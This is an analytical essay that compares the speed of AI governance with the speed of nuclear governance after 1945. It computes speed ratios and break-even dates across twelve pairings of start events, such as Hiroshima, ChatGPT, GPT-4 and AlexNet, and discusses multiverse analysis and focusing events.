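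Researchers began issuing warnings within weeks of GPT-4's release. An open letter dated 22 March asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field, signed it. At the beginning of May, Geoffrey Hinton, who had supervised the work on AlexNet, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May, the heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with that of nuclear war. TIME dates this statement to six months after ChatGPT's release, but it also came eleven weeks after GPT-4's, and its text does not show which release prompted it.

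The case for GPT-4 is that these warnings, and some of the policy that followed, were about dangerous capabilities rather than a popular product. The open letter used GPT-4 as its threshold. The British government announced the taskforce behind the AI Safety Institute 41 days after GPT-4's release. If the comparison ends with the creation of a body that tests advanced models, it seems reasonable to start from the model whose release convinced many people that such a body was necessary.

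ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out too close together to separate their effects. The worries in the open letter can hardly all have formed in the eight days after GPT-4's release. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, and spent the time until March testing and adjusting it. Microsoft had been running a version of it in Bing since February, but confirmed this only on the day of the release. March 2023 is still a better start date for governance than August 2022, even though the capability already existed, because officials could not have responded to a model that OpenAI had kept private.

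Moving the start date from ChatGPT to GPT-4 shortens the interval to every later event by 104 days, which is almost a third of the time from ChatGPT to the British institute.

### First responses to ChatGPT, in days

The following counts run from 30 November 2022, with the days since GPT-4 alongside.

| Date in 2023 | Official response | Days after ChatGPT | Days after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | Italy's privacy regulator orders limits on ChatGPT | 120 | 16 |
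| 11 April | China publishes draft rules on generative AI | 132 | 28 |
| 24 April | UK announces its AI taskforce | 145 | 41 |
| 7 July | House of Lords committee announces its inquiry | 219 | 115 |
| 15 August | China's rules take effect | 258 | 154 |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | 334 | 230 |
| 2 November | UK launches its AI Safety Institute | 337 | 233 |
| 8 December | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | 373 | 269 |

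Italy was first because its regulator did not need a new law. It used the EU's existing data protection rules to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked the service there until late April. The regulator also cited a leak of users' data on 20 March. The response took ten days if counted from the leak.

China's rules were the first in the table written specifically for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other material. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so the government was regulating Chinese companies launching their own products. The rules took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT's release and about four months after the first draft.

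The American and European entries both left much of the regulation unfinished. According to TIME, much of the 63-page executive order told government departments to write guidance or reports, and experts told the magazine that firmer regulation would need an act of Congress. The European agreement of 8 December was a political deal on a law that the EU had been working on for more than two years. Officials still had to settle the details, and most of the obligations would apply only later.

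Seven of these eight events could support the claim that governments responded to ChatGPT within a year, but the events range from a parliamentary inquiry to binding rules.

### A count of regulatory events before and after ChatGPT

One researcher has tried to measure whether ChatGPT changed the pace of regulation. The researcher chose regulatory events from 2015 to 2025 by hand and combined this list with a database of worldwide news coverage and figures on how often people searched for AI on Google. The list averages 0.15 events a month before ChatGPT, or about one every seven months, and one a month afterwards. The researcher knew of no direct regulatory response to AlexNet or to AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016.

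The increase is large enough that it is probably real. It fits the table above and supports the view that governments were responding to what the public could see. But the counts are small. If the averages cover the whole period, they amount to about 14 events in the nearly eight years before ChatGPT and 37 in the three years after it. Adding a few overlooked events from 2017 or 2018 would noticeably shrink the increase, and events from those years are easier to miss because far fewer people were tracking AI policy then. The list also begins more than two years after AlexNet, so it could not have included an early response to the 2012 contest.

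The researcher then tested what might have caused the rise. One possibility is that news coverage increases public interest, which then leads to regulation. The tests gave little support to the first step. Search interest helped predict how positive later news coverage would be, but coverage did not help predict search interest. The amount of coverage did not help predict regulation either, once the researcher controlled for searches. The tests were inconclusive on whether public attention itself leads to regulation. Laws, news coverage and AI capabilities all increased after 2022, which makes it difficult to tell which of them caused the others to increase.

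This leaves the choice of start date partly open. If public attention causes regulation, there is a good argument for counting from ChatGPT's release, when the pressure began. If governments were reacting to AI's growing capabilities, or finishing work they had already begun, the release may only have coincided with an increase in regulation that would have happened anyway.

The same researcher also measured how long governments took to regulate particular AI systems, and the results show how easily a start date can mislead. The count for China ends on 15 August 2023 for both ChatGPT and GPT-4, because the same rules covered both. China's response time is therefore 8.5 months for ChatGPT but only 5 months for GPT-4, which came out later. The researcher gives a similar warning about the EU, where a single law ended the count for several systems. The researcher also puts China's draft rules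 about 170 days after ChatGPT, in mid-May, which seems to be a mistake, since the draft came out on 11 April, 132 days after ChatGPT.

### Starting in 1950 or 1956

Some people would start much earlier. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing published a paper in which he asked whether machines could think and proposed a test to find out. The name "artificial intelligence" dates from 1956. Both dates are natural places to begin a history of the field, and they don't depend on opinions about which recent system mattered most.

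The British institute was created 73 years after Turing's paper and about 67 years after the field was named. Counting from either date makes every government look extremely slow, but for most of those years there was very little to regulate, partly because the research kept disappointing people. The National Science and Technology Council notes that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty. A law passed in 1960 on the basis of his prediction would have governed machines that did not exist.

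Calling a government slow normally implies that it could have acted sooner. An interval that starts in 1950 mostly measures how long scientists needed to make AI work, so judging governments by it blames them for the pace of the research.

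## How the twelve pairs of dates change the result

Three nuclear start dates and four AI start dates make twelve pairs. Anyone who compares the two technologies has to pick one pair, often without mentioning it. With the end points for national bodies, the choice can make AI governance look eleven times as fast as nuclear governance or eleven times as slow.

The speed ratio puts all the pairs on one scale. It is the nuclear interval divided by the AI interval:

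speed ratio = (nuclear end point − nuclear start date) ÷ (AI end point − AI start date)

A ratio above 1 means AI governance was faster. A ratio of 2 means nuclear governance took twice as long as AI governance, and a ratio of 0.5 means it took half as long.

### Hiroshima and ChatGPT, step by step

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, according to the US Department of Energy. The nuclear interval is therefore 360 days.

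OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* dates the institute's launch to 2 November 2023, so the AI interval is 337 days.

Dividing 360 by 337 gives 1.07. Nuclear governance took about 7 per cent longer than AI governance, a difference of 23 days.

The British government connected this start date with this end point. The ministerial foreword to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) calls the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". But an account quoted by Willison (2023) describes many OpenAI employees as unaware that the launch had happened, and the highest bid in a staff betting pool on first-week users was 100,000. Starting instead on the fifth day, by which time ChatGPT had a million users, gives an AI interval of 332 days and a ratio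 of 1.08, so the choice of day hardly matters here.

The choice of event matters far more. Starting at GPT-4 cuts the AI interval to 233 days and raises the ratio to 1.55. Starting at AlexNet lengthens the interval to 4,050 days and lowers the ratio to 0.09.

### National bodies

Dividing the intervals in the same way for all twelve pairs gives these speed ratios, with the intervals in days in brackets. The nuclear intervals end at the Atomic Energy Act, and the AI intervals end at the UK AI Safety Institute.

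| Nuclear start date | AlexNet (4,050) | GPT-3 (1,253) | ChatGPT (337) | GPT-4 (233) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter (2,556) | 0.63 | 2.04 | 7.58 | 10.97 |
| Chicago pile (1,338) | 0.33 | 1.07 | 3.97 | 5.74 |
| Hiroshima (360) | 0.09 | 0.29 | 1.07 | 1.55 |

AI governance comes out faster in eight of the twelve pairs. The ratio of the nuclear interval to the AI interval is highest for the earliest nuclear date and the latest AI date, and lowest for the latest nuclear date and the earliest AI date. The highest ratio is 123 times the lowest. The extremes always fall at these two pairs because an earlier start lengthens an interval and a later start shortens it.

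In two of the pairs, AI and nuclear governance took nearly the same time. Hiroshima with ChatGPT and the Chicago pile with GPT-3 both give a ratio of 1.07, although the waits are about a year in the first pair and about three and a half years in the second. If Congress had passed the Act a month sooner, the Hiroshima and ChatGPT pair would have favoured nuclear governance.

### UN bodies

The UN General Assembly passed *Establishment of a Commission* (1946) on 24 January and established its scientific panel on AI on 26 August 2025. The match is loose because the panel's remit excludes military uses of AI. With these end points, AI governance looks much slower.

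| Nuclear start date | AlexNet (4,713) | GPT-3 (1,916) | ChatGPT (1,000) | GPT-4 (896) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter (2,367) | 0.50 | 1.24 | 2.37 | 2.64 |
| Chicago pile (1,149) | 0.24 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Hiroshima (171) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

With UN bodies in place of national ones, AI governance is faster in five of the twelve pairs, and in none of those that start at Hiroshima. Every ratio is lower than with national bodies because the UN created its atomic commission 189 days before the US Act, which shortens every nuclear interval, and its AI panel 663 days after the British institute, which lengthens every AI interval. The ratio for Hiroshima and GPT-4 drops from 1.55 to 0.19.

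One could object that the AI interval should end on 22 September 2024, when the UN General Assembly decided to establish the panel, according to its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). That would shorten every AI interval by 338 days. The ratio for Hiroshima and ChatGPT would rise from 0.17 to 0.26, and the ratio for the pile and ChatGPT from 1.15 to 1.74, but no pair's ratio would cross 1, so the count would stay at five.

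The two tables also differ in which start date affects the ratio more. For national bodies, the AI date matters more. Moving it from AlexNet to GPT-4 multiplies the ratio by 17, while moving the nuclear date from Hiroshima back to the letter multiplies it by 7. For UN bodies, the nuclear date matters more, with the same changes multiplying the ratio by 5 for AI and 14 for nuclear.

There is no similar table for the International Atomic Energy Agency or the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because AI has no end point to match them.

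### Why short intervals change most

Moving a start date back adds the same number of days to a short interval as to a long one, so the short interval grows by a larger percentage.

If the AI interval is A days long, moving its start date d days earlier lengthens it to A + d days and multiplies the speed ratio by A ÷ (A + d). When A is large compared with d, this multiplier is close to 1, so the ratio hardly changes.

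Using GPT-4 as the start date instead of ChatGPT, which came out 104 days earlier, raises the speed ratio for the British institute by 45 per cent (337 ÷ 233 = 1.45), whichever nuclear date is used. The same choice raises the ratio for the UN panel by 12 per cent. Moving the AlexNet date by 104 days would change the institute's ratio by less than 3 per cent.

The real uncertainty about AlexNet's date is much smaller than that. ImageNet released the full results thirteen days after the deadline people usually count from, and using the later date changes the ratio for the institute by 0.3 per cent. A thirteen-day shift would change the ratio by 4 per cent if counting from ChatGPT and by 6 per cent if counting from GPT-4.

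Changing the nuclear start date works in the same way, except that an earlier start raises the ratio. Roosevelt heard about Einstein's letter ten weeks after its date, and counting from that day lowers every ratio for national bodies in the letter's row by about 3 per cent. Starting from the Trinity test, only three weeks before Hiroshima, would have a larger effect, raising the ratios in the Hiroshima row by 6 per cent for national bodies and 12 per cent for UN bodies.

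The ratios most favourable to AI are also the least stable, because they come from the shortest AI intervals, where moving the start date by a few weeks makes a visible difference. The ratio has no upper limit as the AI interval shrinks. If the count began on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, it would end a day later with the launch of the institute, and AI governance would look 360 times as fast as the American response to Hiroshima. Nobody proposes that start date, but each step towards it from AlexNet makes governments look faster even though they acted no sooner.

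### Ratios and days

Subtracting one interval from the other, rather than taking their ratio, often makes the difference look smaller. With Hiroshima and GPT-4 as the start dates, nuclear governance took 55 per cent longer than AI governance, but the gap is 127 days, or about four months. Holidays, an election or a slow committee could cause a delay of that length in almost any legislature.

Two pairs of dates can also give similar differences in days but very different speed ratios. Among the UN pairs, AI governance is 767 days slower when the count starts at the pile and GPT-3, and 725 days slower when it starts at Hiroshima and GPT-4, a gap of roughly two years in both cases. The speed ratios are 0.60 and 0.19, so AI governance is somewhat slower in the first case and more than five times slower in the second. The second ratio is so low because the UN took only 171 days to respond to Hiroshima.

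The ratio can also change a great deal while the gap in days barely changes. For national bodies, pairing the letter with ChatGPT puts AI governance 2,219 days ahead, and pairing it with GPT-4 puts it 2,323 days ahead. That increases the lead by less than 5 per cent but the ratio by 45 per cent, from 7.6 to 11.

The difference in days is more useful for knowing how long people lived without rules, and the ratio is more useful for comparing the pace of two processes that ran on very different timescales. A headline such as "eleven times faster" is easy to misread without the two intervals behind it, and adding them (here, seven years and less than eight months) takes only a few words.

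### Break-even dates

A reader who accepts none of the four AI start dates can instead calculate a break-even date for each nuclear date. This is the AI start date at which the two intervals are equal. AI governance looks faster if it started after the break-even date and slower if it started before.

To find it, set the speed ratio to 1 and solve for the AI start date:

break-even date = AI end point − (nuclear end point − nuclear start date)

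The Atomic Energy Act came 2,556 days after Einstein's letter. The British institute launched on 2 November 2023, and 2,556 days before that was 2 November 2016. The same calculation gives the other dates.

| Nuclear start date | Break-even date, national bodies | Break-even date, UN bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter | 2 November 2016 | 4 March 2019 |
| Chicago pile | 4 March 2020 | 4 July 2022 |
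| Hiroshima | 7 November 2022 | 8 March 2025 |

For national bodies, the disagreement is about when AI became something to govern. If nuclear governance is counted from the letter, AI governance was faster as long as its start date is after the break-even date of 2 November 2016. All the language models came out after that date, but AlexNet came out before it, as did the White House's review of AI, by three weeks.

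If the nuclear start date is Hiroshima, the claim holds only when the AI start date is after 7 November 2022. ChatGPT was released 23 days after that date. Starting instead at the end of August 2022, when OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, gives a ratio of about 0.84, which means the AI response was slower.

The result in the UN column is much less open to dispute. If the nuclear count starts at Hiroshima, AI governance at the UN was slower for any reasonable choice of AI starting event. For AI governance to be faster, its count would have to start after 8 March 2025, almost two years after GPT-4 and more than five months after the Assembly decided to create the panel. It is hard to justify starting the count after that decision.

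### Counting the favourable pairs

AI governance is faster in eight of the twelve national pairs, but this count is not two-to-one evidence that governments have acted faster on AI.

Researchers have faced the same temptation when analyzing data. In a multiverse analysis, they repeat one analysis under every defensible combination of choices to see how much the answer depends on them. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, give the example of a claim that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. Other researchers ran the analysis in 1,728 ways and found that the claim depended on choices such as whether to leave out unusual storms.

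It would be a mistake to assume that the most common answer across the twelve pairs of dates is probably the right one. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, call this mistake the "illusion of probability", a term they take from earlier work on how to display results from many runs. They say the inference can fail because the combinations may not be equally likely to be correct, and because they may depend on each other, which makes their agreement look more impressive than it is. Both problems apply to the start dates.

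The twelve national ratios are not independent, because they all come from seven intervals, three nuclear and four AI. Every ratio in the letter's row is 7.1 times the one below it in the Hiroshima row, so the Hiroshima row adds no new information about AI. An error in one AI date would change three ratios.

The eight favourable results follow from the two near-ties. Because Hiroshima with ChatGPT is above 1, every pair with the same or an earlier nuclear date and the same or a later AI date must also be above 1, which accounts for six of the eight. The other two are the pile with GPT-3 and the letter with GPT-3, and the second follows from the first. If the British institute had opened three months later, both near-ties would have gone the other way and the count would have dropped from eight to six. All twelve pairs also time the same two events, the Atomic Energy Act and the opening of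 the British institute, so they are weaker evidence about how governments behave than twelve pairs of different technologies would be, and even that would be a small sample.

The count also depends on which start dates are on the list. Without AlexNet, AI governance is faster in eight of nine pairs. With Turing's 1950 paper and the naming of the field in 1956 added to the full list, it is faster in eight of eighteen. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) sets out the mathematics without assuming that the combinations are a random sample of possible analyses, or that the frequency of a result is a probability. The start dates here are the ones that people writing about AI and nuclear history happen to use, so they are certainly not a random sample.

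Adding more pairs of dates would not help. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that each tried many combinations of analysis choices on the same surveys of teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One team concluded that any link was small. The other disagreed with some of the first team's choices, ran its own combinations focusing on girls and social media, and found a substantial negative link. Linde and colleagues describe a political science study with 3.6 billion combinations, whose results suggested that findings in the field were fragile. A critic objected that many of the combinations broke the assumptions of the statistical method, and removing most of the unjustified ones made the results more stable.

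Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, calculate how quickly combinations that include a poor option can outnumber those that don't. Five choices between two options each give 32 combinations. If one option is better justified in every choice, only one combination (3 per cent) uses the better option throughout. The start dates involve just two choices, but if one nuclear date and one AI date are right for a given question, eleven of the twelve ratios don't answer it.

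A more cautious approach, which Rohrer and colleagues also discuss, is to treat every result as possible and none as more probable because it occurs more often. This requires every pair of dates to be justified. For national bodies, it would place AI governance anywhere from eleven times faster to eleven times slower than nuclear governance, a range too wide to be useful. Narrowing the range requires reasons for dropping particular pairs.

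Averaging the twelve national ratios does not solve this problem, because the result depends on which interval is the numerator, and that choice is only a convention. Dividing the nuclear interval by the AI interval gives an average of 2.9, which makes AI governance look almost three times as fast. Dividing the AI interval by the nuclear interval gives an average of 1.9, which makes nuclear governance look almost twice as fast.

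## Which AI event corresponds to which nuclear event

The pairs with the most extreme ratios start the two counts at different kinds of event. One pair starts the nuclear count at Einstein's letter, a private warning about a weapon nobody had built, and the AI count at GPT-4, a finished product anyone could pay to use. With those start dates, AI governance comes out eleven times as fast, but no working bomb existed for six of the seven years in the nuclear interval. The pair at the other extreme starts the nuclear count at Hiroshima, when a city was destroyed, and the AI count at AlexNet, when a program competed in a photograph-labelling contest.

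One way to rule out such pairs is to start both counts at the same kind of event. Two start dates that meet this condition are a **matched pair**. Most of the dates people propose mark one of five kinds of event: the point when scientists have good reason to think the technology is possible, a warning from experts to government, a working demonstration, public awareness, and the first mass harm.

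The table gives the most plausible candidates for each kind, with the speed ratio for national bodies.

| Kind of event | Nuclear date | AI date | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific possibility | Discovery of fission, December 1938 | AlexNet, September 2012 | 0.69 |
| Expert warning | Einstein's letter, August 1939 | Open letter, January 2015 | about 0.8 |
| Expert warning | Einstein's letter, August 1939 | Open letter, March 2023 | 11.4 |
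| Working demonstration | Hiroshima, August 1945 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 0.29 |
| Public awareness | Hiroshima, August 1945 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 1.07 |
| First mass harm | Hiroshima, August 1945 | None so far | none |

If the 2015 letter counts as the AI warning, AI governance is not clearly faster in any matched pair in the table, but if the 2023 letter does, it is much faster in one pair. The rule therefore gives a usable answer only if people can agree on which AI event belongs in each row, and that choice is difficult in every row for a different reason.

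### Scientific possibility

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, when he knew of no element in which it would work. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) lists only one other person, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, who had the idea before news of fission came out in January 1939. After that, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and J. Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility independently within about a week. In April, Joliot-Curie's team in France published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a reaction. The discovery of fission is a better marker of scientific possibility than Szilard's idea because it let other physicists reach the same conclusion without his help.

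AlexNet is the nearest AI equivalent to Hahn's discovery of fission, since it also changed what experts in the field thought would work. But the conclusions they could draw from it were much narrower. By 29 April 1939, four months after Hahn's discovery, the New York Times had printed an article on the possibility of large fission explosions, whereas AlexNet's results in the 2012 image contest did not suggest anything comparable.

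The GPT-3 paper gave researchers better grounds than AlexNet did for expecting systems that could do many kinds of work. Using it instead raises the ratio from 0.69 to 2.2. The choice depends on which technology one thinks governments should have governed. AlexNet suits a study of neural networks in general, and GPT-3 suits a study of general-purpose models like those the British institute tests.

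Turing's paper of 1950 is closer to Szilard's idea of 1933. Both men described something that nobody yet knew how to build.

### Expert warnings

Einstein's letter has more in common with the open letters about AI than with AlexNet. Einstein used his reputation to tell a head of government about something he expected others to build. AlexNet's creators were entering a contest and had no message for governments.

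In January 2015, AI researchers and others signed an open letter calling for more research on keeping AI systems reliable and beneficial. Another that July called for a ban on autonomous weapons. The March 2023 letter also asked governments to step in if the labs would not pause their training.

All of these writers published their warnings, whereas Einstein wrote privately to one man. Einstein also urged Roosevelt to speed up the experimental work, while the signatories of 2023 wanted work to stop for at least six months. Niels Bohr is a better nuclear match on content, because he worried about an arms race after the war. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) report in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that he took his concerns to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt that August. The Atomic Energy Act came a little over two years after Bohr saw Churchill. Pairing that interval with the one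 that followed the 2023 letter gives a ratio of about 3.6, and using the January 2015 letter instead gives about 0.25.

Szilard had approached a government even earlier. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 and offered the patent to the British War Office to keep secret. The War Office had accepted it by 1936, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It is doubtful whether this was a warning. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it is unclear whether he wanted to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, and the patent did neither.

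New warnings about AI also keep appearing. *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026) mentions an open letter in which more than a thousand insiders at leading AI companies, including the head of Anthropic, call for a deliberate slowdown. The letter came too late to be a start date for the British institute, which was already almost three years old, but a future historian might use it as the start date for a treaty.

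Using the first warning on which officials acted as the start date would leave out any delay from earlier warnings they ignored. For nuclear technology, that date would be October 1939, when Roosevelt set up the Uranium Committee. A smaller problem is that this response was weak. By Ord's figures, the government spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of the programme as in the first three.

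### Three events on one day

Hiroshima was a demonstration, a public revelation and a mass killing on the same day. In AI, the first two came separately. GPT-3 showed specialists in 2020 that a single model could follow instructions for many tasks, and the public found out from ChatGPT two and a half years later. Nothing since then has killed people on the scale of Hiroshima, so AI has no start date if the killing is what made Hiroshima important. Otherwise, the result depends on which model is chosen. Counting from GPT-3, AI governance took three and a half times as long as nuclear governance, but counting from ChatGPT, the two took almost the same time.

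Political scientists call events such as Hiroshima "focusing events", meaning crises or disasters that suddenly draw attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a definition by co-author Thomas Birkland. Under this definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm or reveals that harm could follow, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and policymakers learn about the event at almost the same time.

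Hiroshima fits every part of this definition. ChatGPT's release was sudden, and politicians heard about it when everyone else did, but it did not devastate any place or group, and people could disagree about whether it revealed a danger. Zaidi and Dafoe had this difficulty in mind when they listed a "Visceral Example of Danger" among the differences between nuclear technology and AI. They add that the accident risks of AI can seem theoretical or even fantastical, whereas anyone can understand what a nuclear bomb does.

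Releasing a model is also an odd counterpart to using a weapon. Gibbons points out that the harm from an AI model comes later, when people use it maliciously at scale. She quotes two experts who see nothing in the nuclear world comparable to releasing a general-purpose capability to the public. A count from a model's release therefore starts before most of the model's effects, good or bad, while a count from Hiroshima starts with the bomb's effects.

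A pandemic may be a better comparison for AI than a bombing. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that Covid-19 did not fit the classic definition of a focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic and the harm built up over months, but it still profoundly affected what Congress and the American media discussed. They also cite research finding that openings for new policy come from accumulated experience with a problem and seldom from single events. If governments are learning about AI in this way, any single start date will misrepresent the process.

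People who care more about reactors than bombs could match the Chicago pile with GPT-3. Long before there was a product for the public, each showed specialists that the technology worked. With this match, the ratio is 1.07. Its weakness is that secrecy accounts for more than two and a half years of the nuclear interval and none of the AI interval.

### Where studies of regulatory delay start counting

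Researchers have measured how long governments take to regulate other technologies, and they do not agree on a starting point either.

In informal notes from June 2013, one writer defined regulatory lag as the gap between a technology becoming feasible and governments regulating it. By this measure, American lawmakers took about two decades to deal with people who tricked telephone networks into giving them free calls. Another example in the notes is high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. It became possible in about 1998. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, in what is known as the flash crash. On 10 June, the US financial regulator published rules that halted trading in certain large companies' shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes.

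The regulator took twelve years to act if the count starts when high-frequency trading became feasible, and 35 days if it starts at the crash. Both figures are correct, and the difference between them is larger than any in the nuclear and AI comparison. (The writer thought the early rules did little about high-frequency trading itself, so the end point is open to dispute as well.)

The same writer found nuclear weapons hard to date because governments controlled them from the beginning, so there was no private industry for regulators to catch up with, and because no effective worldwide control followed. The notes give only a rough estimate of a lag of at least five years if the early proposals for international control had succeeded.

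The date of feasibility also depends on which danger is meant. In a discussion of the notes, the writer suggested starting the count for consumer drones at either their first major military use or the point at which an ordinary person could afford one capable of serious harm. Each date marks when a particular danger became feasible, and the two could be years apart. For AI, someone worried about faked text might start with GPT-3, while someone worried about help with cyberattacks would need to start with a much later model.

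A 1987 study of dangerous inventions in the United States used a different starting point, the appearance of a prototype that people knew about. It found that government usually settled on a policy quickly if people saw the invention as similar to something familiar, because existing laws and agencies could deal with it. If the invention seemed entirely new, government tended to do nothing for years or even decades, and the eventual response was likely to be federal.

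If the count starts at the recognised prototype, the nuclear start date is Hiroshima, because the earlier reactors were secret, and the AI start date is probably the release of ChatGPT. Parts of the AI record fit the study's pattern. Italy's regulator acted against ChatGPT within four months because it could treat the chatbot as a data protection problem. The bomb fits less well, since Congress passed a law within a year even though it seemed about as new as an invention could be. The war may explain this, because the government already owned the bomb and the factories and had to decide who would run them in peacetime.

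In *Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations*, Coad, Biggi and Giuliani (2021) study how quickly countries respond once they discover that an innovation is harmful. They collected the years in which countries banned leaded petrol, asbestos, the insecticide DDT, plastic bags and smoking in public places, and required drivers to wear seatbelts. A country that was early with one measure was not reliably early with the others, and rich countries were often no quicker than poor ones.

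This result counts against treating speed as a trait of governments. If a country's record on asbestos is a poor guide to its record on leaded petrol, then the American response to the bomb is weak evidence about how any government will respond to AI, whatever the start dates. The nuclear interval can serve as a point of comparison, but there is no strong reason to expect the AI interval to match it.

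Counting from the discovery of harm also requires deciding whose discovery counts. In a chapter on leaded petrol, the European Environment Agency counts from a warning that an expert named Henderson gave in 1925, when companies were just introducing the fuel. The phase-out in the United States and Europe took between 50 and 70 years from then. Counting from when scientists had firmly established the damage would give a shorter delay. The agency's method would start the AI count at a warning letter, while Coad and colleagues' method would start it when researchers showed that AI was causing a particular harm.

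The choice of starting point should depend on the question being asked. Counting from feasibility or from a warning tests whether governments can look ahead, while counting from harm tests only whether they react. If a government prevented the harm altogether, there would be no date to count from.

### Where scholars place AI on the nuclear timeline

Scholars who compare AI with nuclear technology usually have a particular stage of nuclear history in mind. Among the 43 works in Hatz's review, those by Grace and Ord cover the years before the bomb, when scientists knew it might be possible and some tried to control or delay it. Hatz reads this as an implicit comparison with AI today, since AI researchers also expect much more powerful systems soon. Zaidi and Dafoe also discuss those years but concentrate on 1944 to 1951, when governments considered putting nuclear technology under international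 control.

Where a writer places AI on the nuclear timeline affects the verdict as much as the start date does, but this choice is often harder to notice because it doesn't require naming a specific day. If AI is still in its equivalent of 1944, governments are well ahead of the nuclear timetable, since at that point there was only secret planning, with no atomic energy law or UN commission. Governments compare much less well if AI has reached its equivalent of 1951. By then the United States had a law and a powerful commission, and the UN had spent years negotiating over a plan for international control.

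None of these scholars was trying to measure speed. Zaidi and Dafoe chose their years because they were a rare time when great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race and influential Americans considered giving up their monopoly. They caution that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome, and advise learning from how people made decisions rather than from how things turned out. Ord compares the history to "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and warns against using it as a map. These are also reasons to distrust a single ratio, because one shock could have changed the length of an interval too.

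Hatz also finds that the early works in her review often dealt with the 1940s, while more recent ones tend to draw on later stages such as the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and arms control. She suggests that this shift may reflect AI's rapid development, and that the most relevant comparison might change faster than researchers can publish. A simpler possible explanation is that the shift reflects what scholars are working on more than how far AI has come. People who design institutions look for institutions to copy, and nuclear history had few of those before 1957.

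Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she reviews, give a reason to doubt that AI has reached the later stages. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other, which gave both an interest in stopping the spread of the bomb. They see no similar shared interest among the main AI powers yet. According to several other works, states have not agreed on the dangers of AI the way they agreed on the dangers of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

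Röhrlich questions whether there was such agreement after Hiroshima. She considers it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and notes that several leading figures of the time thought they could not stop it. When Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, he wanted to limit the spread of weapons, but also to promote civilian nuclear technology, make it look legitimate, and draw public attention away from the bomb. She says scholars comparing AI and nuclear energy should avoid "ahistorical juxtapositions".

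Her account weakens the case for measuring the time taken to create the IAEA from Hiroshima, because governments were not working towards the agency for all of that time. Starting from Eisenhower's speech in December 1953 gives about three and a half years, which is a fairer measure of how long states needed to set up an agency once a leading power wanted one. AI has no equivalent speech that all sides accept as a starting point for negotiations.

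Röhrlich's warning does not rule out matched pairs, but it is a reason to check the circumstances of each event. Hiroshima and ChatGPT match as moments of public awareness. But Hiroshima came at the end of a world war, the weapon belonged to a government, and the countries that had to agree on controls had just been allies, whereas a private company released ChatGPT in peacetime. Any of these differences could have changed how fast governments acted, and the ratio of 1.07 does not separate their effects from the effect of the technology.

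### Whether AI has had its Hiroshima

In July 2026 the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting (Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*). The following month, Garton Ash put the chance of some kind of AI disaster at more than 90 per cent. Both assume that such an event has not happened yet.

If they are right, a count from the first mass harm has not started for AI. The British institute and the UN panel were both created before any such harm, whereas the Atomic Energy Act came 360 days after the bombing of Hiroshima. One could fairly argue that today's governments have already done better than those of the 1940s, which had no public institution for nuclear technology until after that bombing.

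However, the existing bodies may not be able to prevent the disaster. The British institute can test models but cannot forbid them. The think tank Chatham House says that most current AI governance is limited to transparency, sorting systems by risk, or voluntary restraint, and that few measures would constrain the development of the most advanced systems. Setting up a weak body early may therefore not count as governing the technology early. If the proper end point is a body strong enough to prevent mass harm, AI governance has not reached it.

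Chatham House doubts that companies and rival states will accept binding limits on AI without a crisis, because they currently have too much to gain from the technology. Its researchers argue that a crisis could change this by forcing quick decisions and weakening those who would otherwise block an agreement. They point to the Chernobyl nuclear accident, which led to international safety rules, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to stricter banking rules. In both cases, experts had long understood the risks, but resistance to new rules gave way only after the failure.

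On this account, the time from feasibility or from a warning to government action mostly measures how long it takes for something to go badly wrong. Governments would look slow when timed from either of those points but fast when timed from the first harm, as the American financial regulator did after the flash crash.

Chatham House adds that crises have not reliably led to good governance, and that the outcome depends on earlier technical and institutional preparation. Even weak early bodies can help with that preparation. An AI institute with trained staff and tested methods might be as useful after an accident as the wartime draft bill was to Truman. But Congress rejected that bill, which shows that early preparation can also turn out to be the wrong kind.

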